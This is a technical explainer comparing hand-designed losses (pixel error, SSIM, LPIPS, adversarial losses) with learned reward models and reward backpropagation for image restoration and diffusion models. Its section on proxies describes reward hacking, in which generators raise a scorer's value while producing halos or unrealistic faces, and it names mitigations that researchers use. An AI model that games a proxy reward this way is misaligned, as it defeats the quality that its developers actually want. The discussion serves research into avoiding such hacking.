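# Hand-designed losses or learned rewards: choosing how to train on human judgment

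## How a training objective stands in for human judgment

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps to raise or lower one number, the training objective. It is called a loss if training lowers it and a reward if training raises it. Sometimes the task itself provides the number, as when a chess program wins or loses. For many tasks, though, the only real test is whether people find the output good, and people can often recognise a good image, summary or answer without being able to say exactly what makes it good. Training then needs something computable to stand in for their judgment. A designer can write a formula by hand, or researchers can fit a model to human judgments and then either send its gradients back into the network or optimize its score with reinforcement learning.

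A restoration network, for example, takes a blurry photograph and outputs a repaired one that should look good. Engineers usually make the training data by blurring sharp photographs, so they still have the originals. Blur destroys information, so many different sharp photographs could have produced the same blurry one, and some of the possible repairs look much better than others.

With an engineered loss, a designer writes a formula that compares the repaired image with the sharp original. The simplest version adds up the squared differences between pixels. This can blur edges, because when an edge could plausibly lie in either of two places, the average of the two has the lowest expected squared error. Designers therefore add perceptual losses, which compare structure or network features, and adversarial losses, which come from a second network trained to tell repairs from real photographs.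 All these terms have a derivative with respect to every pixel, and backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer) uses those derivatives to compute the gradient for each weight.

To train a restoration network by reward backpropagation, researchers first show people pairs of repaired photographs and record which one they prefer. They use these preferences to fit a reward model, a network that gives any image a score. They then freeze the reward model and compute how its score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. From this, the chain rule gives how the score would change with each of the restoration network's weights, just as it would for a handwritten formula.

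Reinforcement learning can use the same reward model but relies only on its score. The restoration network produces several repairs of one photograph, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring repairs more likely. *IRPO* (2025) trains restoration networks this way with GRPO, which compares each output with others sampled from the same input.

### Where the score comes from and how training uses it

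These routes differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The score can come from a designer's formula or from a model fitted to human ratings, and training can use the score's derivative or only its value. These choices can be combined in four ways.

| Source of the score | Training uses the derivative | Training uses only the value |
|---|---|---|
| A designer's formula | Engineered loss | Reinforcement learning on a fixed metric or rule |
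| A model fitted to human ratings | Reward backpropagation | Reinforcement learning on a reward model |

Both distinctions appear in the literature on diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (Ding and Jin, 2024) sorts the methods for fine-tuning on a reward by whether they use the reward model's gradient. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes rewards that are already known from those that researchers must learn from data.

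In the top right cell, a method that ignores derivatives uses a formula that has one. The reward in *IRPO* combines PSNR, a rescaled pixel error, and SSIM, a formula for structural similarity, with an aesthetic score and an expert-judgment score that offer no usable derivative. When one part of a mixed reward lacks a derivative, the simplest course is to treat the whole reward as a single number and ignore the derivatives of the other parts.

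Interpreting the evidence requires keeping these choices separate. If reinforcement learning on a reward model beats a perceptual loss at deblurring, the gain could come from the human ratings, from the way training used them, or from both, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. Practical systems also combine training methods. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one restoration system that uses supervised training for simpler kinds of damage and reinforcement learning for harder ones.

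### Proxies and reward hacking

Whichever combination a designer picks, the objective is a proxy that only partly matches what people want. This is as true of pixel error as of a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two functions, a proxy reward that training can compute and a ground truth reward that captures the intended behaviour exactly. Training raises the proxy reward in the hope that the ground truth reward will rise with it.

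In reward hacking, the proxy's score goes up while the quality people care about goes down. For instance, a scorer that has learned to associate crisp edges with good photographs might give the highest score to an image with harsh halos around every object, and nothing in the training procedure would penalize this.

*FinPercep-RM* (2025) addresses reward hacking in super-resolution, the task of adding detail to low-resolution pictures. It attributes the problem to image-quality scorers that lack fine-grained perception, and introduces a reward model that also locates local defects, trained on 30,000 images with artificial flaws in known places. This stricter model reduced hacking but made training unstable, so the generator was trained first with a simpler version and then with harder ones in stages. *Enhancing Blind Face Restoration through Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward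 that combines a face model trained on human preferences, a general image-quality score and a term for fidelity to the person's identity. It adds another term that ties training to the true photographs, because a network that only maximizes reward may exploit the scorer's biases and produce unrealistic faces.

But a proxy can be wrong without doing damage. Shang and colleagues analyse which outputs gain probability during policy gradient training, the kind of reinforcement learning used here. An error on an output that the model almost never produces has a negligible effect. Some errors even help. If a mediocre output is much more likely than an excellent one, training can settle on the mediocre output for a very long time, and a proxy that scores it too low helps the model avoid this. The proofs assume a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with language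 models, accuracy measures that weigh errors by their harm usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. How often a reward model agrees with people therefore only partly indicates how well it will work as an objective.

### Fitting a reward model to pairwise choices

People find it hard to give a photograph a consistent mark out of ten and easier to say which of two they prefer. The usual way of turning such choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect the strengths noisily. If the reward model gives image A the score r(A) and image B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

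P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

For each recorded choice, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the image the person actually chose:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected).

Suppose the model scores two repaired portraits at 2.0 and 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers the higher-scoring portrait. If the person chooses that portrait, the loss is 0.20 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses the other one, the loss is 1.70 and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient about four and a half times as large as in the first case. If about 82 in 100 raters prefer the first portrait, these adjustments cancel out on average and the gap stays near 1.5.

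The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The model also has no separate parameter for disagreement in taste. If half the raters prefer smooth skin and half prefer visible pores, two portraits that differ only in this way get equal fitted scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

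Raters can only look at an image and give an answer, but a reward model built as a neural network also provides the derivative of its score with respect to each pixel. Reward backpropagation needs this derivative. Uehara and colleagues point out that it therefore requires a differentiable reward model even when accurate feedback is already available from a source without derivatives, such as a physical simulation. Reinforcement learning can use that feedback directly.

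### Two ways to estimate which way to move

A small example shows what a method gains or loses by using the derivative. Suppose the generator has a single weight θ and outputs x = θ + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3, and training starts at θ = 0. The average reward is −(θ − 3)² − 1. At the start, this equals −10 and its slope is 6, so a correct update increases θ. In a real network, nobody can compute this average exactly, so training has to estimate the slope from samples.

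The derivative-based estimate, called the pathwise or reparameterization estimator, holds the noise fixed and measures how the reward would change if θ moved a little. For one sample, it is −2(x − 3), which equals 6 − 2ε at θ = 0.

The value-based estimate differentiates the probability of each output, not the reward. The average reward is the integral of p(x; θ) · r(x), where p is the probability density of x, r is the reward, and only p depends on θ. Since the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, the slope of the average reward is the average of r(x) times the derivative of log p(x; θ). For this normal distribution, the derivative of log p is x − θ, which is the noise ε, so one sample of the estimate is the reward multiplied by the noise that produced it. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, and policy gradient methods build on it.

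Both estimates average exactly 6. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) state in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the two agree on average whenever the reward is differentiable and the randomness is noise added to a central value, as it is here. Individual samples look very different, though.

| Noise ε | Reward | Derivative-based estimate | Value-based estimate | Value-based, after subtracting the mean reward |
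|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −25 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| −1 | −16 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| 0 | −9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 18 |

The variance of a single sample is 4 for the derivative-based estimate and 222 for the value-based one. Every positive ε gives a value-based estimate that is zero or negative, so about half of the samples move θ in the wrong direction. The average is correct only because the samples in the right direction are larger. The last column shows the standard fix, which is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the reward. This does not change the average estimate because ε averages zero. Subtracting the mean reward of −10 cuts the variance to 82 and the share of wrong-direction samples to about 6 percent. Even the best constant, −12, leaves a variance of 78. GRPO similarly compares each output's reward with the mean of its group. With the mean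 reward as the baseline, it still takes about 20 value-based samples to match the precision of one derivative.

The gap widens with the size of the output. Suppose there are 1,000 such coordinates, each with its own weight and noise, and the reward is the sum of their 1,000 terms. The derivative for one weight still has a variance of 4, because differentiation removes the terms that do not depend on that weight. The value-based estimate multiplies one coordinate's noise by the total reward, which includes the noise of the other 999, so its variance rises to about 38,000 even with the mean subtracted. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, describe the general effect, in which every extra term in the reward adds variance, whether or not it depends on the weight in question.

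A smooth parabola favors the derivative-based estimator, however. Mohamed and colleagues compared the estimators on several simple functions, and the derivative-based one had lower variance than the value-based one on quadratics like this. Its variance grew as they made functions sharper, and in some ranges it exceeded that of the value-based estimator. They found no ranking that holds for every function.

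The derivative must also be of the right function. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) trained four small Gaussian policies on a two-dimensional test function. One used only reward values, one used the true derivative, and two used the derivatives of learned approximations, one accurate and one inaccurate. All three derivative-based runs were far steadier than the value-based run. But steadiness doesn't prove accuracy, and Voelcker and colleagues concluded from the experiment that the approach needs either the true gradient or a strong learned substitute. Human judgment has no true gradient available, so training on it this way depends on the quality of the substitute.

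With a step in place of the parabola, the reward is 1 if x exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the probability that x exceeds 3, which is about 0.00135 at θ = 0 and still rises smoothly with θ. But the reward is flat on both sides of the step, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Every derivative-based sample is therefore zero, and training makes no progress. The value-based estimate still averages to the correct slope, about 0.0044 at θ = 0. Training with it is slow at first because only about one draw in 740 gets a reward, but if θ reaches 2, about one in six does.

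Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use a step of this kind to show how derivatives can mislead in robotics, where contact between objects makes outcomes change abruptly. They point out that every derivative sample is zero, so the measured variance is also zero, and an engineer who judged the estimate by its variance would think it perfect. Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes the derivative correct on average but may not help much in practice, because nearly all samples still land on the flat parts and the rare ones on the ramp give enormous derivatives.

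How much this matters outside such examples is less certain. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed the problem in controlled tests. But on standard simulated robotics tasks, they got strong results by mixing the two estimators according to their variance, without trying to detect jumps. This evidence comes from robotics rather than photographs, but it is a reason not to assume that every discontinuity ruins a derivative.

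Much of the later disagreement between the three routes arises because a derivative can replace many samples when the reward is smooth but carries no information when the reward is a step. A repaired photograph is a grid of continuous values, and a neural reward model can supply a derivative for each of them. A test that a program either passes or fails gives a step reward. Text raises a further difficulty because a language model writes by choosing discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). As Asadulaev and colleagues explain, sampling a token breaks the chain of derivatives even when the reward model is smooth.

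## The case for writing the loss by hand

The designer of a restoration network usually knows a good deal about the task. The sharp originals show exactly what the network should have produced, and vision research gives some guidance on which errors people notice. The case for an engineered loss is that the designer should put this knowledge directly into the objective instead of hoping that a model will learn it from people's choices. Much of the work on such losses corrects flaws in squared error.

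### Why squared error blurs

Take a single pixel beside an edge of uncertain position, whose original was either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. If the network outputs the value c, the expected squared error is

½c² + ½(1 − c)².

The expected squared error is lowest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, compared with 0.5 for choosing black or white. Training therefore pushes the network towards a gray that never occurs in the real data. In general, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the input, weighted by their probability.

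In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) compared two ways of reconstructing a very noisy picture made of 100 small black-and-white images, mostly handwritten digits. Minimizing squared error produced a blur, because it averages the possible originals. The other rule avoids averaging by picking the single most probable original. But about one in eleven images in their dataset was blank, and all the blanks were identical, so this rule filled more of the picture with blanks as the noise grew. Avoiding averaging is therefore not enough to make outputs look like the data.

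### Comparing structure with SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004). It is based on the hypothesis that human vision is adapted to extract the structure of a scene, which doesn't depend on how brightly the scene is lit. SSIM therefore compares brightness, contrast and structure separately.

Around each pixel, SSIM takes a small window from image A and the same window from image B. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each window and the covariance σ_AB between them. These go into three ratios:

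luminance = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)

contrast = (2σ_A σ_B + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

structure = (σ_AB + C₃) / (σ_A σ_B + C₃)

Each ratio equals 1 when the windows match in that respect. The small constants prevent division by nearly zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045. SSIM is the product of the ratios, averaged over the image. A higher SSIM is better, so a designer can use 1 − SSIM as the loss.

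This differs from squared error. For example, several kinds of change to a patch with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 can all produce a mean squared error of 0.01.

| Change to the patch | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter by 0.1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Contrast cut in half | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated noise added | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Wang and colleagues made the same point with a photograph of boats, which they damaged in several ways while holding the squared error nearly constant. The uniformly brightened version had an SSIM score of 0.99, the blurred one 0.71 and a heavily compressed one 0.69. They then compared SSIM with people's quality ratings for 344 compressed images, and it predicted the ratings better than pixel error and two other measures on every criterion they used. Because SSIM has a derivative, they could also follow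 its gradient from a noisy picture that scored 0.30, keeping the squared error fixed. Going uphill, they reached 0.93, with the local structure of the original well preserved. Going downhill, they reached −0.54, and parts of the picture had reversed contrast.

SSIM has faults too, and *Understanding SSIM* (2020) finds cases where its scores differ badly from what people see. The luminance ratio is far too sensitive near black. A black image and one at brightness 2 out of 255 look the same, but they score about 0.62. Black against brightness 26 scores about 0.01, so nearly every shade from dark gray to white scores close to zero against black. A fine checkerboard of black and white pixels can look identical to a flat gray from a normal distance, but this pair scores 0.0036. Users often convert color images to gray first, and then visibly different colors can score 0.99. *Understanding SSIM*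 concludes that the index can steer a network in the wrong direction when used as a loss. It also cites earlier work that found a close mathematical relationship between SSIM and squared error measured over the same small windows, which weakens the claim that SSIM captures something specifically perceptual.

### Comparing features from a trained classifier

Pixel error and SSIM both compare what lies at the same position in two images. If a patch of grass shifts sideways by a pixel, both can change a lot, though a viewer would hardly notice. A feature loss compares the images after a neural network has processed them. The designer takes a network that can already classify photographs, freezes it and runs both the output and the original through it. Each layer of the classifier produces a stack of maps, called channels, and each channel records how strongly some learned pattern occurs at each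 position. For a layer with M channels of height H and width W, the loss is

L = (1 / MHW) · Σₘ ‖Φₘ(output) − Φₘ(original)‖²,

where Φₘ is the m-th channel. Backpropagation passes through the frozen classifier just as it does through a frozen reward model.

Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, used perceptual losses to train networks that transform an image in a single pass. In style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture, their network matched the look of an earlier method that optimized each image separately, and ran about a thousand times faster. In super-resolution, replacing the pixel loss with a perceptual loss gave more pleasing pictures.

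At least part of the success of feature losses seems to come from basic properties that image classifiers share with human vision, even though classifiers aren't trained to judge qualities such as sharpness. In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method from neuroscience and fed classifiers striped patterns of varying fineness and angle. They scored each channel by how strongly it responded to changes in fineness where human vision is most sensitive, and by how selective it was for angle. High-scoring channels predicted people's quality ratings better than low-scoring ones, and a small set of good channels could do better than the whole layer.

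The designer still has to choose a classifier and a layer. In *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) tested 14 classifiers at four layers each, both for measuring image similarity and for training networks to perform super-resolution, divide images into regions and compress images into short codes. The best results came from versions of VGG, an old and simple design, without batch normalization, a common training aid. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of classifier, and better classifiers did not reliably make better losses. Earlier projects had mostly copied the choice from one another or given no reason for it. Writing the loss by hand can therefore involve a lot of trial and error with parts that nobody designed for the purpose.

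### LPIPS and the line between designed and learned

The feature loss above gives every channel the same weight. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) asked whether they could get better weights from human judgments. The resulting metric is called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS).

They collected about 484,000 judgments. For each, a person saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the original, usually in about three seconds. Some distortions were traditional, such as blur, noise, compression and warping. Others came from 96 small neural networks that the team trained to produce typical network artifacts. For testing, they added outputs from real systems for super-resolution, video deblurring, colorization and generating in-between video frames.

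To compare patches x and x₀, LPIPS runs both through a frozen classifier. At each position in each layer l, it scales the list of channel activations to length 1, giving ŷ for one patch and ŷ₀ for the other. It then multiplies the difference in each channel by a weight w, squares the results and adds them up, averages over positions and sums over layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) · Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{hw} − ŷ₀^l_{hw})‖².

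The symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. The VGG version has 1,472 channel weights, which Zhang and colleagues fitted using a small additional network. That network takes each of the two distorted patches' distances from the original and predicts which patch the person chose.

Most of the improvement over older measures came from the classifier features, before any fitting to human judgments. Each measure earned credit equal to the share of people who agreed with its choice, so choosing the same patch as four of five people earned 80 percent. People scored 73.9 percent across the test sets. Squared pixel distance scored 63.2 and SSIM 63.1, while features from three classifiers, without fitting, scored between 67.0 and 68.9. On the outputs of real systems, fitting the channel weights added between 0.3 and 1.5 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried fitting all the classifier's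 weights to the human judgments. This raised agreement on distortions like those in training but lowered it on outputs from real systems.

That result is good evidence for writing the loss by hand, since fitting the measure further to human choices made it less general. But it comes from small patches in one dataset with artificial training distortions, so it does not show that learned measures in general transfer badly.

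LPIPS also shows that the difference between designed and learned objectives is one of degree. SSIM contains nothing fitted to data. A feature loss uses a classifier trained on labeled photographs but not on judgments of image quality. LPIPS adds a thin layer of weights trained on such judgments, and its fully adjusted version is built much like a reward model. But Zhang and colleagues asked people which patch was more similar to an original, whereas a typical reward model learns which output people prefer and needs no original. LPIPS counts as an engineered loss here because the designer chose the formula and the features, and human judgments only set the balance between channels.

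### The adversarial loss

All these losses compare an output with one particular original. An adversarial loss instead measures how easily a second network, the discriminator, can tell outputs from real images. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a probability that it is real. In the form that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), training repeats these steps:

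1. Draw a batch of real images and have the generator produce a batch of its own.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise the average of log D(real) + log(1 − D(generated)).
3. Hold the discriminator fixed, and use its derivative with respect to the generated images to adjust the generator so that D(generated) goes up.

In the original game from *Generative Adversarial Networks*, the generator minimizes log(1 − D(generated)), a term the discriminator is trained to raise. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) notes that maximizing log D(generated) works better in practice. Early in training, the outputs are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. If D is 0.01, the derivative of the original loss with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion to a probability, has a size of only 0.01. For the replacement it is 0.99, so the generator gets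 a useful signal even when its outputs are poor.

The uncertain pixel shows why this discourages blur. If the network always outputs 0.5, a discriminator can identify every output, because real pixels are only ever 0 or 1. If the network outputs 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, the best a discriminator can do is output one half every time. In theory, the game reaches its optimum when the distribution of outputs equals the distribution of real data.

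*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof of convergence assumes direct updates to the functions that the networks compute. Real training updates the weights of deep networks instead, so the proof does not apply. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the usual failures: the networks can cycle instead of converging, the generator can collapse onto a few kinds of output, and the discriminator's loss may be a poor guide to how good the images look.

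An adversarial loss is also the least handwritten of the engineered losses. The designer chooses the adversarial setup and the real images, but what counts as realistic depends on the discriminator's weights, which change throughout training.

### The tradeoff between fidelity and realism

A discriminator that receives only the output would accept a sharp photograph of the wrong scene, so the loss for a restoration network also needs a fidelity term. Blau and Michaeli proved that realism and fidelity conflict. They measure distortion as the average dissimilarity between output and original, under any formula that is zero for identical images. They measure perceptual quality as the distance between the distribution of outputs and the distribution of real images. The second measure relates directly to tests in which people try to spot the fakes. With equal numbers of real and restored images,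 an ideal observer succeeds with probability ½ + ½·TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

The perception-distortion function gives the smallest achievable distance from real images at each permitted level of distortion. The theorem states that this function is convex and never rises as the permitted distortion grows. It assumes that the damage destroys information, making exact recovery impossible, and that the network receives only the damaged image. Convexity also requires the chosen distance between distributions to be convex in its second argument, which is true of most common choices. The result holds for any distortion formula, including SSIM, feature losses and squared error.

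The function never rises, because a looser limit cannot make the best achievable result worse. A companion theorem about the minimum of a distortion formula matters more to designers. The outputs that minimize a formula may match the distribution of real images for a particular task, but if only one method reaches the minimum, an arbitrarily small change in the data can break the match. If several methods tie, as can happen with feature losses, at least one of them fails to match. So no formula that only compares outputs with originals can guarantee realistic results across tasks. Blau and Michaeli did find a milder tradeoff for measures that capture the content of an image.

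For squared error there is an exact formula. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, measured realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the square root of the lowest average squared distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If P is the permitted distance from real images, the lowest achievable squared error is

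D(P) = D* + (P* − P)² for P below P*, and D* otherwise.

Here D* is the error of the averaging solution and P* is its distance from real images. For the uncertain pixel, D* is 0.25. Turning a constant 0.5 into an even mix of 0 and 1 moves all the probability by 0.5, so P* is 0.5. A perfectly realistic output must then have an error of 0.25 + 0.5² = 0.5. A direct count gives the same result, because a random choice between 0 and 1 has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

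| Output for the uncertain pixel | Expected squared error | Distance from real pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 at random | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.5 | 0 |

The middle row is the average of the other two outputs. Freirich and colleagues proved that such averages are always optimal in this setting, so an engineer with one accurate model and one realistic model, each the best of its kind, can reach every compromise between them by mixing their outputs. The first steps away from blur add little error. Reducing the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the error by only 0.01, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 raises the error by 0.09.

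Blau and Michaeli had already shown that perfect realism is possible with at most twice the lowest possible squared error. The pixel reaches this limit because the input contains no information about which value is right. Usually the input contains some information, and the increase in error is smaller. For a normally distributed signal with variance 1 and noise of the same variance, the lowest possible error is 0.5, and a perfectly realistic estimate can have an error of about 0.59. Picking one of the possible originals at random, in proportion to its probability, is just as realistic but has an error of 1.

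Engineers can move along the tradeoff by training on

loss = distortion + λ · adversarial loss,

where a larger λ favors realism. Blau and Michaeli did this for the noisy digits, and as λ increased the results went from blurred and accurate to sharp and less accurate. One of their networks had the same squared error as the most-probable-original rule and looked far more realistic. They also compared 16 super-resolution methods under several distortion measures. In every comparison, no method achieved both very low distortion and very good perceptual quality, which they scored with an automatic measure of naturalness. Among the methods closest to the limit, those with lower distortion looked worse.

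This theory both supports and weakens the case for handwritten losses. It explains what each term is for and gives the designer a single, visible setting, λ, for the compromise. A low λ may be best for medical imaging, because invented detail could mislead a doctor, while a higher one can be acceptable for a holiday photograph. But the theory does not show which λ people would choose. It also defines quality as resemblance to real images, and people may want something else. If viewers prefer portraits with smoother skin than real photographs have, the theory counts the smoothing as a loss of quality.

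### What a designer gains

The most practical advantage of writing the loss by hand is that nobody has to collect preferences for each new task. Wang and colleagues applied SSIM to their test images without any training. LPIPS needed a large collection of human judgments, but other projects can reuse the fitted weights. A discriminator needs only examples of good images. For restoration, the training pairs take almost no effort to produce.

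Engineered losses also use the original image, which contains far more information than a rating. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Under squared error, the derivative for each value is proportional to the gap between the output and the true value, so one image pair provides a correction for every value. Reinforcement learning gets one score for the whole image. Backpropagating through a reward model also gives a derivative for every pixel, so a dense gradient alone does not favor engineered losses. But those derivatives point towards whatever raises the score, while an engineered loss with a reference pulls the output towards a known correct image. A reward model without access to the original cannot distinguish recovered detail from convincing invented detail.

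A hand-written loss can also stay fixed and open to inspection. *Understanding SSIM* found the metric's faults through algebra and a few test images, and anyone who reads the formula can predict that dark regions will cause trouble. This argument is strongest for pixel error and SSIM. A feature loss stays fixed during training, but it contains a classifier that is hard to interpret. An adversarial loss changes during training and is also hard to interpret.

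These advantages depend heavily on having an original to compare against. A text prompt such as "a fox in the snow" has no single correct picture, and a loss that compared every output with one picture of a fox would penalize good alternatives. For open-ended generation, a designer can still use examples to define what realistic images look like, but a formula for similarity to the right answer is much less useful.

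### Engineered losses in current systems

Recent generative models still use squared error, but in a different role. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) restore images with a flow map, a model that turns noise into an image in a few steps. They train it with squared error to predict the direction in which a partly noisy image should move, not the finished image. The model learns an average direction at each point, and following these directions from random noise leads to individual realistic images instead of their mean. When restoring an image, a user can adjust a setting to move the result between the blurred, accurate extreme and the sharp, realistic one. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that this traces the optimal tradeoff exactly for one simple class of normally distributed data, and they observed similar behavior on photographs of faces.

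In *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) get similar control from an existing diffusion model. Their method computes an estimate with low error, adds noise to it, and generates the detail again. Adding more noise makes the result more realistic. In both cases, restoration research still works within the tradeoff between low error and realism, but the user can adjust the balance after training instead of having the training loss fix it.

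Reinforcement learning systems also use handwritten formulas. In *IRPO* and the face restoration system described earlier, the formulas protect fidelity while learned scores rate quality.

Researchers have also turned discriminators into rewards. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO, using a discriminator's output as the reward. Training therefore ignored the discriminator's derivative, although it was available. In one version, the discriminator started as PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences. Whenever generated images scored higher on average than a set of reference images, the team took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained PickScore to rate the references higher. Another version replaced the preference model with a small classifier on top of DINO, a general-purpose vision network.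 The team trained the classifier to tell reference images from generated ones, both as whole images and patch by patch.

In human comparisons, the PickScore version won 70.0 percent of the time against Flow-GRPO, a standard method that optimizes a fixed reward. *The Image as Its Own Reward* describes this figure as image quality in one place and as aesthetics in another. The DINO version won 72.4 percent of the time on aesthetics against the original Stable Diffusion 3. These results suggest that a moving, example-based target can correct some faults of a fixed preference model. But Mao and colleagues generated the reference images with another image model, Qwen-Image, so some of the improvement may come from imitating that model's style.

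## The case for sending gradients back through a learned judge

A reward model can score an image for a prompt such as "a fox in the snow" without a correct picture to compare it with. Reinforcement learning uses only that score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) argue that when the reward is differentiable, reinforcement learning "discards useful information", namely the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. They accept that reinforcement learning works with any reward, but many rewards are already differentiable, or programmers can rewrite them so that they are.

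Those derivatives are only useful if the scores track what people like. The best early evidence is *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fitted a reward model to about 137,000 comparisons between generated images. The model agreed with an individual annotator 65.3 percent of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers agreed with one another more often (71.2 percent) than with the model (64.5 percent). They also ranked six image generators by hand, and the model's average scores gave the same order. FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the human ranking. Six generators is a very small sample, and the FID scores came from a different set of prompts, but the result fits the suspicion that resemblance to real photographs is a poor guide to what people prefer.

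### One update, step by step

A diffusion model learns from images mixed with random noise. If x₀ is a clean image and ε is noise, the mixture at noise level t is x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε, where σ_t grows with t until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt, and predicts the noise. Call its prediction ε̂. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean image,

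x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t.

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, makes this estimate, mixes slightly less noise back in and repeats. Clark and colleagues used 50 such steps and a sampler called DDIM, which adds no new randomness along the way, so the prompt and the starting noise determine the result. Their base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder network turns the final latent into pixels.

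Every operation in this chain has a derivative. One training update therefore goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise.
2. Run the denoising steps and decode the final latent into an image.
3. Score the image with the reward model.
4. Compute how the score would change with each pixel, and use the chain rule to carry this back through the decoder to the final latent.
5. Carry it back through the denoising steps, from the last to the first. All the steps share the same weights, so each adds its own term to the gradient.
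6. Change the denoising network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

The reward model and the decoder stay frozen. The gradient again comes from the pathwise estimator, with the starting noise held fixed and 50 network calls between the noise and the output.

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of all those calls. Storing them takes about a terabyte of GPU memory for a single image, according to Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. Like Clark and colleagues, they reduced this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and gradient checkpointing. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, and training changes only those two. This cut the trainable numbers from 800 million to about 800,000 and halved the memory. Gradient checkpointing keeps a few intermediate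 results and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. With both techniques, the full gradient took about 15 gigabytes and fitted on one GPU.

### Where each method cuts the gradient

The main methods all differentiate a reward model's score, and they differ mostly in how far back through the denoising steps they carry the gradient. Carrying it back through every step eventually became feasible, but it turned out to be a bad choice.

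| Method | What the reward model scores | Steps that receive a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | An estimate of the clean image, made partway through | One step, chosen at random near the end |
| DRaFT | The finished image | All of them |
| DRaFT-K | The finished image | The last K |
| DRaFT-LV | The finished image and re-noised copies of it | The last one, repeated with different noise |
| AlignProp | The finished image | The last K, with a new random K each time |

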